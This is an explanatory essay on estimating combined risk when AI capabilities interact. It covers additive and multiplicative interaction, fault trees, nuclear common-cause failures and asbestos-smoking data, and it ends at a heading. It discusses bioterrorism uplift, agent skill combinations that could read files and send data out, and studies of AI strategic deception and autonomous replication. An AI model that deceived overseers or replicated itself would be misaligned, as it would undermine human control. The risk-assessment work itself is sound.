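# Interaction effects between AI capabilities in estimates of combined risk

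## What it means for two capabilities to interact

Two factors interact when the effect of one on the probability of a harm depends on whether the other is present. Epidemiologists have used this idea for decades to work out whether two exposures together cause more disease than their separate effects would suggest. The same question applies to AI, because several of a model's capabilities may affect the risk of the same harm.

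In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) imagines a future AI system that can teach laboratory skills to people who lack them (the "AI Lab Coach") and help someone plan an operation (the "AI Ops Coach"). In Righetti's risk model, the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic is about 0.15% a year if AI has neither ability and about 1.05% if it has both, a rise of 0.9 percentage points. Would adding together the rise from each ability alone give the same 0.9 points?

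The risk from two AI capabilities together is not necessarily the sum of what each adds alone. A plan is of little use to someone who can't do the laboratory work, so help with planning might add almost nothing until coaching in that work is also available, and then add a lot. The combined risk could also be smaller than the sum. If both capabilities mostly help with the same obstacle, whichever arrives first removes it and the second adds little.

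### The four cells

Answering the question requires four probabilities, one for each combination of the two factors. Laboratory coaching is factor A and planning help is factor B. The two digits after p show whether A and B, in that order, are present (1) or absent (0), so p00 is the baseline risk with neither factor and p11 is the combined risk with both. The numbers below are invented and far too high for this harm, but they keep the arithmetic easy.

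| | No planning help | Planning help |
|---|---|---|
| **No laboratory coaching** | p00 = 1% | p01 = 2% |
| **Laboratory coaching** | p10 = 3% | p11 = 6% |

Coaching alone raises the risk from 1% to 3%, so its separate effect, p10 − p00, is 2 percentage points. Planning help alone raises it from 1% to 2%, so its separate effect, p01 − p00, is 1 point. If the two effects added, the combined risk would be 1 + 2 + 1 = 4%. This is the additive expectation, p10 + p01 − p00. The formula subtracts p00 because the 3% and the 2% both include the 1% baseline, so adding them would count it twice and give 5%.

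The combined risk in the table is 6%, which is 2 points more than the additive expectation. Those 2 points are the interaction:

interaction = p11 − (p10 + p01 − p00)

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), an introduction for epidemiologists, uses the same quantity and calls the combined effect super-additive when the quantity is positive and sub-additive when it is negative. If p11 had been 3.5%, the interaction would have been −0.5 points and the effects would have been sub-additive, even though having both factors would still be worse than having either one alone.

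The formula can also be written as (p11 − p01) − (p10 − p00), which is perhaps more useful. Coaching adds 2 points without planning help and 4 points with it. Anyone who measured coaching alone and assumed its effect would stay the same would therefore estimate only half of its true effect once planning help was available. The tutorial draws a similar lesson for public health: when the interaction is positive, removing one exposure does more good among people who have the other. By the same logic, a safeguard that blocks coaching reduces risk more once models can also plan.

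Three measures for comparing risks are common in this literature. The risk difference is one probability minus another, so going from 1% to 6% is a difference of 5 percentage points. The risk ratio is one probability divided by another, here 6. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 6% risk means odds of 6 to 94. The odds ratio is one odds divided by another, here about 6.3. The worked example above uses differences. The same table shows no interaction on the risk ratio scale, because coaching triples the risk, planning doubles it, and the two together multiply it by six, the product of their separate effects. A claim about interaction therefore means little unless the scale is specified.

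### Capability, uplift and risk

The rows and columns of the table are capabilities, but the numbers inside it are risks, and the two are easy to confuse.

A capability is something a model can do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, narrows this to what a system can do under ideal conditions, when people draw out its best performance and give it enough resources. A system's propensity, by contrast, is what it tends to do in ordinary use.

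Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's or group's performance at a task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues count a language model as uplifting novices if they perform better with it than with the internet alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) is stricter, reserving "real uplift" for cases where a beginner becomes able to perform a complex technical task competently in practice. Some writers also use "uplift" for a rise in the risk itself, so it is worth checking which meaning applies to a given figure.

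The risk is the probability that the harm happens. That depends on the model, but also on how many people try to cause it, what they already have and who is there to stop them.

The gaps between these can be large. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), presents two findings together. In one study, non-experts with an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a 153-person trial in a working laboratory, access to mid-2025 models did not significantly affect whether participants completed a series of tasks. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and newer models may well do better. Still, someone who read only the first result would expect a much bigger change in risk than someone who read only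 the second.

(Also, 4.7 times the odds is not 4.7 times the probability. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, the figure would imply 54% with the model, or 2.7 times as many. Starting from 2%, it would imply almost 9%, which is about 4.4 times as many.)

A test score is an even less direct measure of risk, partly because it gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a pass shows a model can do something, whereas a fail may only show that the testers didn't get the best out of it. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers put better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt.

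It is also hard to know what a near-perfect score on a public biorisk benchmark implies about bioweapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the tests that eight AI companies had used. The public benchmarks among them had all saturated rapidly, meaning that models had come close to the maximum score, and they left out many of the complications of real laboratory work.

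*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, includes a composite score that multiplies how often a model complies with harmful requests by how severe its answers are. *FUSE* describes the score's units as rubric points per query, not a calibrated probability of real-world harm. Ten more points near the bottom of such a scale may not change the risk by as much as ten more points near the top.

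The effects of two capabilities can be additive on a test even when their effects on risk are not. CSIS compares a would-be attacker to someone on a ladder below a gate. The attacker's money, expertise and equipment are rungs, AI can add more, and the harm becomes feasible only when the attacker reaches the gate. If the attacker is two rungs short and each capability adds one, the attacker needs both to reach the gate. A test that counted rungs would give each capability the same score and show no interaction.

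Actors differ in how many of the necessary capabilities they lack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes lone actors as gaining mainly information and troubleshooting help while still lacking expertise and practical skill. Organised groups can pool people and facilities to make the same information usable. Defences also matter, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that one capability may pose a manageable risk in one context and an intolerable risk in another.

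Estimating risk from a score therefore requires an explicit model of how the harm occurs. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) express expected harm as the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from each success. A capability could raise any of the three. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the baseline risk and has experts judge how far evidence such as a benchmark score should shift each part of the model.

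### One capability at a time

AI companies mostly write their safety rules one capability at a time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve company policies by the evaluation organisation METR, lists capability thresholds first among the shared elements. A capability threshold is the level at which a specific capability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. Anterola and colleagues treated cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research as separate domains when they compared Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026. Thresholds measured different things even within one domain. For cyber risk, OpenAI's "High" threshold depended on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depended on the additional harm to expect from it, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

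Such thresholds are practical to test against, but at best they cover the cells of the table in which only one factor is present. *The Loss of Control Playbook* criticizes thresholds for individual capabilities because they do not usually include the risk from compounding capabilities, such as capability A at one level together with capability B at another. Its literature review found no consensus on how to account for that risk.

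Developers have known about this since at least 2023, when Google DeepMind's *An early warning system for novel AI risks* announced a framework for testing models for extreme risks and stated that "the most high-risk cases will involve multiple dangerous capabilities combined together". The underlying paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception and long-horizon planning, and recommends research into which combinations would be the most dangerous. It also notes that the user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes provide a capability the model lacks. This complicates filling in the table, because a model with only one of two dangerous capabilities may in practice already belong in the p11 cell.

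DeepMind's statement is only about the level of the combined risk, not the interaction. As long as each capability still raises the risk when the other is present, having both is worse than having one, whether the effects are super-additive, sub-additive or exactly additive. For example, a combined risk of 3.5% would still be the highest number in the invented table. The statement is therefore very likely true, but we can't infer from it whether adding up separate estimates gives an answer that is too low or too high.

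*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closer to a claim about interaction. It argues that several moderate abilities may support effective action once someone combines them in a suitable workflow, so an assessment should examine both individual capabilities and how they interact in the deployed system. If none of those abilities would achieve much alone, the effect is super-additive. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect.

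Measurements are lacking partly because there are so many combinations. Nine capabilities make 36 pairs, and if each capability is either present or absent, there are 512 possible profiles. Testing every pair is feasible when each check is quick. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) started from 651 "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents, that had each passed a safety policy individually. A program then checked all 211,575 pairs for forbidden combinations, such as the ability to read files together with the ability to send data over a network. This screen does not measure the risk of each pair. A match only makes a pair a candidate for closer inspection, and the share of matches is not a rate of successful attacks.

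Research on loss of control, where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system, has the same gap. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. They graded the evidence for each property separately, and they list as a limitation that they had no formal model of how the properties contribute jointly.

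Studies that compare a world with AI to a world without it usually fill two of the four cells. In a typical trial, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, one group has a language model and the other has only the internet. The model has all of its abilities at once, so the trial compares neither factor with both, and it measures success at a task rather than risk. A study of one capability by itself would give p00 and p10. Righetti's scenario with the two coaches gives p00 and p11. A baseline risk of 1% and a combined risk of 6% are consistent with two effects of 2.5 points each that add, and equally consistent with two abilities that have no effect separately. Elsewhere in the same report, though, Righetti discusses how greater ability and greater willingness to attack would compound each other, and warns that ignoring interaction effects may lead to a large underestimate of the total risk.

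Filling in the missing cells with results from other studies can distort the estimated interaction. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against directly comparing uplift estimates across written benchmarks, computer analyses and supervised laboratory work. If p10 came from a written test and p01 from a laboratory trial, they would differ partly because of the method used, and the interaction calculated from them would include that difference.

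## What probability theory says about when effects add

Whether two effects add depends on how the harm comes about. Each capability makes the other more valuable if they help with different steps that must all succeed, but slightly redundant if they help with separate ways of causing the same harm.

Engineers have long handled both cases with fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an accident to the combinations of smaller events that could produce it. In the NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) trace the method to American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s. In a fault tree, an AND gate joins steps that must all succeed for the harm to occur, while an OR gate joins alternative routes, any one of which is enough.

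The calculations below start from the assumption that steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. This assumption is often false, and dropping it changes the results a lot.

### Required steps

Suppose an attack requires both laboratory work and planning, and an attacker without AI has a 10% chance of managing each. The baseline risk is then 10% × 10% = 1%. Laboratory coaching raises the chance of managing the laboratory work to 50% but leaves planning at 10%, so the risk with coaching alone is 5%. Planning help alone also gives 5%. With both, the risk is 50% × 50% = 25%.

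Each factor alone raises the probability from 1% to 5%, an increase of 4 percentage points. If the effects added, both factors together would give 1 + 4 + 4 = 9%. The true figure is 25%, almost three times as high, so the interaction is 16 percentage points.

In a hypothetical group of 100 attackers, coaching increases the number who can do the laboratory work from 10 to 50. Without planning help, one in ten of the extra 40 succeeds, so coaching adds 4 successful attacks. With planning help, half of them succeed, so the same coaching adds 20.

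In general, if one factor raises the chance of its step by a and the other raises the chance of a different step by b, the interaction is a × b (here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). Because both numbers are positive, adding the separate effects always underestimates the combined risk when the required steps are independent. The error can be trivial. If each factor raised its step from 10% to only 11%, the combined risk would be 1.21% and the additive expectation 1.20%. Adding gives far too low an answer when each factor multiplies the chance of its step several times over, which is only possible if that chance was low before.

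Multiplying works better here. The multiplicative expectation, p10 × p01 / p00, is 5% × 5% / 1% = 25%, which is correct. Each factor alone makes success five times as likely, and together they make it 25 times as likely.

The gap widens with more steps. Three steps at 10% give a baseline of 0.1%. Raising any one of them to 50% gives 0.5%, an increase of 0.4 percentage points, so adding three such increases to the baseline predicts 1.3%. Raising all three to 50% gives 12.5%.

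### Alternative routes

Now suppose the attacker can try two separate routes, each with a 10% chance of success, and needs only one to work. Both fail 90% × 90% = 81% of the time, so the baseline risk is 19%. If one factor raises one route's chance of success to 50%, both routes fail 45% of the time and the risk is 55%. If both routes have a 50% chance, both fail 25% of the time and the risk is 75%.

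The additive expectation is 55 + 55 − 19 = 91%, which is 16 points too high. Sometimes both routes would have worked, and addition counts those cases twice even though the attacker needed only one success. The error is the same size as before with the opposite sign, −a × b, because preventing the harm now has two required steps: both routes must fail. (Pharmacologists use the same formula as one benchmark for what two drugs should do together.)

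With small probabilities the double counting almost disappears. Let each route start at 0.1% and rise to 0.5%:

- The baseline risk is 0.1999%.
- Raising one route gives 0.5995%.
- Raising both gives 0.9975%.
- The additive expectation is 0.9991%.

The sum is off by less than 0.002 percentage points. Multiplying, which was exactly right for required steps, would give about 1.8% here, nearly double the true figure.

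Engineers call adding the probabilities of separate events to estimate the chance of at least one the rare event approximation. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe it as typically accurate for probabilities below 0.1. Any error is an overestimate. The sum must also be small for the approximation to be accurate. A hundred independent routes with a 1% chance each sum to 100%, but the chance that at least one works is only 63%.

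Even when the total risk is low, the routes must also be separate for their effects to add. Suppose both routes depend on the same funding, which the attacker has a 10% chance of getting. Once funded, each route works 10% of the time, or 50% of the time with AI help. The baseline risk is now 1.9%, help with one route gives 5.5%, and help with both gives 7.5%. Adding the two separate increases to the baseline gives 9.1%, which is about a fifth too high even though every total is below 10%. If the chance of funding were 0.1%, all of these totals would be a hundred times smaller and the sum would still be about a fifth too high. For the sum to be accurate, the chance that both routes would work in the same attempt must be small, given everything they share. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* deals with this by calculating shared steps directly instead of combining the totals for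 each path as though they were separate.

The same methodology has a third kind of gate, CHOICE, for cases where taking one route rules out the others. The result depends on how attackers choose. If half the attackers take each route regardless of which is easier, the risk goes from 10% to 30% with one factor and 50% with both, so the effects add exactly. If attackers always pick the better route, one factor raises the risk from 10% to 50% and the other adds nothing. Real attackers probably fall in between, since they have some idea of what is likely to work but also habits and preferences.

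### Substitutes, bottlenecks and dilution

Two capabilities can also act on the same step. Suppose that planning has a 50% chance of success, and that either live coaching or a very good troubleshooting guide would raise the laboratory work's chance of success from 10% to 50%. The baseline risk is then 5%, and either aid alone raises it to 25%. If the two aids solve exactly the same problems, they are substitutes, and having both still gives 25% rather than the 45% expected if their effects added.

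Overlap is rarely that complete. The coach and the guide might catch different mistakes. If each independently rescued four in nine of the attempts that would otherwise fail, together they would raise the laboratory step to 72% and the overall risk to 36%, still well below 45%.

The opposite extreme is a pair of factors that have no effect unless both are present, like the two keys to a bank deposit box. The risk might be 1% with neither factor, 1% with either one alone, and 25% with both. The separate effects are zero, so the additive expectation is the 1% baseline, and the entire rise is interaction. The multiplicative expectation is also 1% (1% × 1% / 1%). This is the most awkward case for safety testing, because testers could measure each capability's separate effect perfectly, find none, and have no warning of the risk from the pair.

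A bottleneck is a required step that neither factor improves and that remains unlikely to succeed. If the original example of laboratory work and planning also requires a third step with a 1% chance of success, the baseline falls to 0.01%. Each factor alone then gives 0.05%, and both give 0.25%, compared with an additive expectation of 0.09%. The combined risk is still 25 times the baseline, and the additive expectation is still too low by the same proportion. But the interaction is now 0.16 percentage points instead of 16, and even perfect help with the other two steps couldn't raise the risk above 1%.

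So the effects of a pair of capabilities can be strongly super-additive even when the interaction hardly matters. That conclusion can change quickly. A new capability that raised the probability of the third step from 1% to 10% would multiply all of these figures by ten, including the interaction between the other two.

Dilution happens when the harm can also come about in ways that AI doesn't affect. In the two-step attack, the risk was 1% at baseline, 5% with either factor and 25% with both. If other, unaffected routes have a 20% chance of causing the same harm, the total risk is 20.8% at baseline, 24% with either factor and 40% with both. Together, the two factors multiply the risk from the attack by 25 but less than double the total risk.

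The additive expectation for the total is 27.2%, which is still too low, though by a smaller proportion than before. The multiplicative expectation, which was exact for the two-step attack alone, is also too low, at 27.7%, because most of the baseline total is the 20% risk that neither factor affects, and this pulls the ratios toward 1. Someone who had only the totals might conclude that each factor raises risk by about 15% and expect the pair to raise it by about a third, when the true rise is 92%.

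### When steps are not independent

The separate probabilities of two steps don't determine the probability that both succeed. When each step has a 10% chance of success, both succeed 1% of the time if they are independent, 10% if exactly the same attackers succeed at both, and 0% if nobody who can do one can do the other.

It does set limits, known as the Fréchet bounds after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For two events with probabilities p and q:

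max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ probability of both ≤ min(p, q)

max(p, q) ≤ probability of at least one ≤ min(1, p + q)

Two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens, which sets the upper limit on the probability of both. The lower limit matters when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. If two events each happen 70% of the time, they must happen together at least 40% of the time, because their probabilities add up to 140% and the excess over 100% has to be overlap.

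If two steps each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is between 0% and 10%, and it is 1% if they are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is between 10% and 20%, and it is 19% if they are independent. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore cause a much larger relative error when both steps are required than when either is enough. The possible relative error for required steps grows as the probabilities shrink. Two steps that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance would both succeed one time in a million if independent, but possibly as often as one time in a thousand if not.

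Moderate differences between people can produce strong dependence. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one attacker in ten is skilled, with a 91% chance of succeeding at each step, while the rest have a 1% chance. The average success rate at each step is 10%. The two steps are independent for any given attacker, but 8.3% of the whole group succeed at both, because the skilled minority accounts for nearly all the successes at each step.

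Correlation between attackers' abilities also changes the interaction. Suppose that attackers differ only in general skill, so that the top 10% can do both laboratory work and planning unaided. Coaching extends the laboratory work to the top 50%, but the additional 40% still can't plan, so the risk stays at 10%. Planning help alone has no effect either, so testing each capability separately would show no increase in risk. With both, the top 50% can do everything and the risk is 50%. The interaction is 40 points, compared with 16 when the steps were independent.

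However, the combined risk is now only five times the baseline instead of 25 times. Someone who wrongly assumed independence would put the baseline at 1% instead of 10% and the combined risk at 25% instead of 50%. They would underestimate both but greatly overestimate the factor by which AI had multiplied the risk.

One way to allow for dependence between two steps is to estimate the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did. Multiplying this by the chance that the first succeeds always gives the chance that both succeed, even if the steps aren't independent. Stamatelatos and colleagues use this rule for a fuel leak that might cause an explosion, multiplying the chance of a leak, the chance that the leak is big enough, and the chance that a big enough leak meets a source of ignition. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* likewise makes each estimate conditional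 on the success of the steps before it.

This gives a correct baseline, but a new capability that helps people through an early step changes who reaches the later ones, so the later conditional probabilities can change too. In the example with a single scale of skill, everyone who can do the laboratory work unaided can also plan, so the conditional chance of planning is 100%. Once coaching lets the top half through the laboratory step, only 20% of those who get through can plan. An analyst who updated the laboratory step but kept the old 100% for planning would put the risk with coaching alone at 50%, when it is still 10%.

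Another option is to represent the shared cause explicitly. The methodology allows for a common parent, such as the attacker's skill, that influences several steps. For simplicity, it leaves out some other links, including one between the chance of success and the number of people who try. A capability that makes an attack easier, and so more likely to succeed, might well also lead more people to attempt it.

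### Common-cause failure in nuclear power

The nuclear industry has spent decades measuring this kind of dependence. Nuclear plants have backup diesel generators to power safety equipment if the normal supply fails. A plant with two generators loses this backup only if both fail, so both failures are required steps in this kind of accident. If the failures were independent, a second generator would make losing all backup power extremely unlikely.

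But both might have the same design flaw, or the same technician might have made the same mistake on each. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more components fail within a short time because of a single shared cause. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) studied 224 such events involving emergency diesel generators between 1977 and 2012.

Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, calculates failure probabilities for a pair of generators. The chance that one fails to start when needed is about 2.2 in 1,000, so if failures were independent, the chance that both fail would be about 5 in a million. The estimated chance that a shared cause keeps both from starting is between 13 and 32 in a million, roughly three to seven times as high. The range reflects uncertainty over whether the past failures in the data came from tests of generators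 together or one at a time, which affects how many chances there were to observe a joint failure.

These estimates rest on little direct evidence. The US data for 2006 to 2020 contain about 145 independent failures to start and one event in which a shared cause stopped both generators in a pair. Degonish therefore combines the generator data with a prior estimate drawn from many kinds of equipment.

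That prior comes from research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, report that when a failure occurs in a group of two similar components, a shared cause disables both about 2% of the time, and in a group of three, it disables all three about 0.5% of the time. These figures use data from 1997 to 2015 and are roughly half the estimates from 1991 to 2005.

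Even a 2% shared-cause fraction can account for most of the risk that two components fail together. If each component fails one time in 1,000, the chance of both failing independently is one in a million, while the chance of both failing from a shared cause is 20 in a million. If engineers made each component fail a tenth as often without changing that fraction, the shared cause would go from 20 times as likely as the independent double failure to 200 times as likely. Shared causes therefore make up a larger part of the joint risk as the individual components become more reliable.

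The NASA handbook gives an example with three components that each fail one time in 1,000. Multiplying those probabilities gives a one-in-a-billion chance that all three fail. If 1% of failures come from a cause that affects all three, the chance is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as high. The handbook warns that a calculated probability of one in a billion or less usually means the analyst has missed more likely ways the accident could happen.

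How strongly failures are correlated depends on their cause. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, found that shared failure was about two to three times more common than average for environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperatures, and about half as common as average for faults inside a component. They also describe a growing shortage of data, with 164 common-cause events in the US database for 1997–2001 and only 13 for 2017–2020. Fewer events are good for safety, but they make the remaining risk harder to estimate.

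AI risk models have no comparable record. If analysts with records of individual generator failures can estimate a joint probability only to within a factor of two or three, estimates of how much the steps in an AI-assisted attack depend on each other should have much wider margins of error.

### One capability, many steps

A general capability, such as better reasoning or troubleshooting, can act like a shared cause of success rather than failure, because it could help with nearly every step of a project.

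If an outcome requires five steps, each with a 20% chance of success, the baseline risk is 0.032%. If a more capable model doubles the chance at every step to 40%, the risk rises to 1.024%, or 32 times the baseline. An assessor who calculated the effect of each doubling separately and added the five effects to the baseline would predict 0.192%. The interaction is between a single capability's effects on different steps, so testing capabilities in pairs wouldn't reveal it. Testing one step wouldn't reveal it either, because the test would show only a doubling.

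Relying on one model also makes the steps dependent on each other. Suppose a model raises the chance of success at each of two steps from 10% to 90%, but its safeguards keep half of all attackers from using it. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying those averages would give a 25% chance of succeeding at both. The actual chance is 41%, because the same attackers get help with both steps.

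The same dependence makes a good safeguard more valuable. If the developer blocked 90% of attackers instead of half, the share who succeed at both steps would fall from 41% to 9%. This assumes that blocked attackers can't switch to another model, which is doubtful where other models have similar abilities.

### Expected events and the chance of at least one

Risk estimates often cover a year, during which there may be many attempted attacks. It is then easy to confuse the expected number of successful attacks, which can exceed one, with the probability of at least one success, which can't exceed 100%.

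Suppose there are two attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.2. One factor makes attempts five times as common, and another makes each attempt five times as likely to succeed. Either factor alone raises the expected number to 1, an increase of 0.8. Together they give ten attempts at 50% each, or 5 expected successes a year. Adding the two increases to the original 0.2 would give only 1.8, so the effects on the expected number are strongly super-additive. This is the required-steps pattern again, since a success needs both an attempt and a favourable outcome. It applies whenever a model multiplies attempts by success rates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for cyberattacks.

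Engineers commonly use 1 − e^(−λ) to convert an expected number of events, λ, into the probability of at least one, assuming that events occur independently and at a steady rate. An expected 0.2 attacks with neither factor present gives a probability of 18%, 1 with either factor alone gives 63%, and 5 with both gives 99.3%. If the effects on probability were additive, both factors together would give 63 + 63 − 18 = 108%, which is impossible. The two factors are therefore sub-additive for the probability of any attack, even though they are super-additive for the expected number of attacks.

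The probability of at least one success levels off because a single success is enough to produce that outcome. Later successes don't change it, though they can still do damage. That probability may be the right measure for a harm that would be catastrophic even once. The expected number of attacks is more informative for ransomware, because the tenth attack does about as much damage as the first, and a probability near 100% would hide most of the increase in attacks.

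For rare harms, it hardly matters whether the effects are measured in expected events or in probability. If the baseline were 0.002 expected events a year instead of 0.2, the probability would be about 0.2% with neither factor, 1% with either and 4.9% with both. The additive expectation would be 1.8%, so the effects would be super-additive on both measures. With these two fivefold factors, the interaction in the probability turns negative only when the baseline exceeds about 0.17 expected events a year.

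Clustering can lower the ceiling further. An expected five events a year could mean five every year, or fifty every tenth year when some new weakness becomes known. In the second case, the chance of at least one event in a given year is only about 10%.

The table below lists the error from adding separate effects, using the examples above. Steps and routes are independent unless the table indicates otherwise.

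| How the two factors act | Additive expectation | Combined risk | Error from adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| They help with different required steps | 9% | 25% | Too low |
| As above, but unaffected routes dilute the gain | 27.2% | 40% | Too low, by a smaller proportion |
| Neither works without the other | 1% | 25% | Too low, missing the whole rise |
| They help with separate routes, small risks | 0.9991% | 0.9975% | Almost none |
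| They help with separate routes, large risks | 91% | 75% | Too high |
| They fix the same step | 45% | 25% | Too high |
| More attempts and better odds, chance of at least one rare event | 1.8% | 4.9% | Too low |
| More attempts and better odds, chance of at least one frequent event | 108% | 99.3% | Too high |

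## Population studies and the dispute over which scale to use

Medical researchers have measured all four cells of the table in real populations. In two of the best-known cases, the combined risk was several times the additive expectation and fairly close to the multiplicative one. But epidemiologists have disagreed since the 1970s about what such results mean, partly because the same four numbers can show a positive interaction on one scale and a negative one on the other.

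### Asbestos and smoking

In 1979, Hammond and colleagues published lung cancer death rates for 17,800 members of a North American insulation workers' union, whose jobs exposed them to asbestos. For comparison, they used 73,763 men from an American Cancer Society study who had similar backgrounds, such as a high school education at most and a job involving dust or fumes. They adjusted the comparison group's death rates upward because the two groups were followed over different years.

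*Asbestos-Related Diseases* (1984), a report in the medical journal *JAMA*, reproduces the age-adjusted rates, in deaths per 100,000 man-years. A man-year is one man followed for one year.

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smokers** | 11 | 58 |
| **Smokers** | 123 | 602 |

Asbestos alone added 47 deaths to the baseline of 11, and smoking alone added 112. The additive expectation is 11 + 47 + 112 = 170, and the multiplicative expectation is 58 × 123 / 11, or about 649. The actual rate of 602 was 432 above the additive expectation and only 7% below the multiplicative one. Adding the separate effects would have underestimated the combined rate by a factor of 3.5.

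Thompson and Zhao (2023), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, rebuilt an approximate dataset from the published rates. They estimated the interaction at 438 deaths per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 214 to 661, and found no sign that the combined effect departed from multiplication. An interval calculated from the original data would probably be narrower. Their dataset treats the yearly rates as each worker's total risk, which implies about 37 lung cancer deaths among the asbestos workers, but the real study had 276, according to the review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*.

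### Three measures of interaction

Many studies report only risk ratios, so epidemiologists have developed measures of additive interaction that don't need absolute risks. Let RR10 be the risk with factor A alone divided by the baseline risk, and define RR01 and RR11 in the same way for factor B alone and for both. In the insulation workers, the published ratios are 5.2 for asbestos alone, 10.9 for smoking alone and 53.2 for both. (These come from unrounded rates, so they differ slightly from ratios of the numbers in the table.)

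- The **relative excess risk due to interaction**, or RERI, is RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1. Here it is 53.2 − 5.2 − 10.9 + 1 = 38.1. This is the interaction divided by the baseline risk, so an RERI of 0 means that the effects add.
- The **attributable proportion** is the RERI divided by RR11, here 38.1 / 53.2 = 72%. It is the share of the combined risk that comes from the interaction.
- The **synergy index** is (RR11 − 1) / [(RR10 − 1) + (RR01 − 1)], here 52.2 / 14.1 = 3.7. The two exposures together raised the risk 3.7 times as much as their separate effects would if added. An index of 1 means that the effects add.

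Some researchers prefer to leave the baseline out of the attributable proportion by dividing by RR11 − 1. That makes almost no difference here (73%), but it can matter when the baseline is large. VanderWeele's lecture slides, *Interaction Analysis*, give an example where the risk is 10% with neither factor or either one alone, and 40% with both. The whole increase is due to interaction, and the alternative version gives 100%, but the usual attributable proportion is 75% because it counts the 10% baseline as part of the total.

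The RERI is also easy to misread when comparing groups. In an example from *A Tutorial on Interaction*, the risks with neither exposure, only the first, only the second and both are 2%, 3%, 3% and 6% for men, and 1%, 2%, 2% and 5% for women. The interaction is 2 percentage points in both groups, but the RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women, because women have half the baseline risk.

### Later asbestos studies

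Most later studies found a weaker interaction than Hammond's. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, pooled the cohort studies separately. In those studies, which follow exposed and unexposed people over time, asbestos alone multiplied the risk by 2.7, smoking alone by 6.4 and both together by 8.9. Adding the separate effects would give 8.1 and multiplying them would give 17.5, so the combined effect was barely more than additive. The synergy index was 1.11 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.28).

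Results differed in the case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people with and without the disease. The combined ratio was 8.7, closer to the multiplicative expectation of 9.6 than to the additive one of 6.4. The synergy index was 1.44.

The amount of asbestos exposure may explain part of the variation. Safety+Health's *Smoking, asbestos exposure ups workers' lung cancer death risk* reported that in a newer group of North American insulation workers, exposed smokers had more than 28 times the baseline risk, and those who also had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by asbestos, had 37 times. According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, the effects of smoking and asbestos were additive in workers without asbestosis and more than additive in those with it, so a single figure for "asbestos workers" averages over both patterns.

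*Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking*, a systematic review, covered seven asbestos studies. Studies in China, Australia and East London found no clear departure from a multiplicative effect. In a large British cohort, the combined effect also fitted multiplication and was clearly more than additive. Among miners in Quebec, researchers detected no departure from either an additive or a multiplicative effect. Both can't be exactly right if asbestos and smoking each raise the risk, so the Quebec data were probably too sparse to tell them apart.

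(The wording in this literature is treacherous. "No multiplicative interaction" means that the data fit multiplication, whereas "no multiplicative effect" means that they don't.)

*Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis*, which pooled case-control studies, found that the combined effect of asbestos and smoking in men was more than additive for every main type of lung cancer, again with no clear departure from multiplication. In women, the combined effect on small-cell lung cancer was less than multiplicative. Overall, the evidence suggests that the combined effect usually lies between additive and multiplicative, with Hammond's almost exactly multiplicative result at the high end.

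### Oral contraceptives and factor V Leiden

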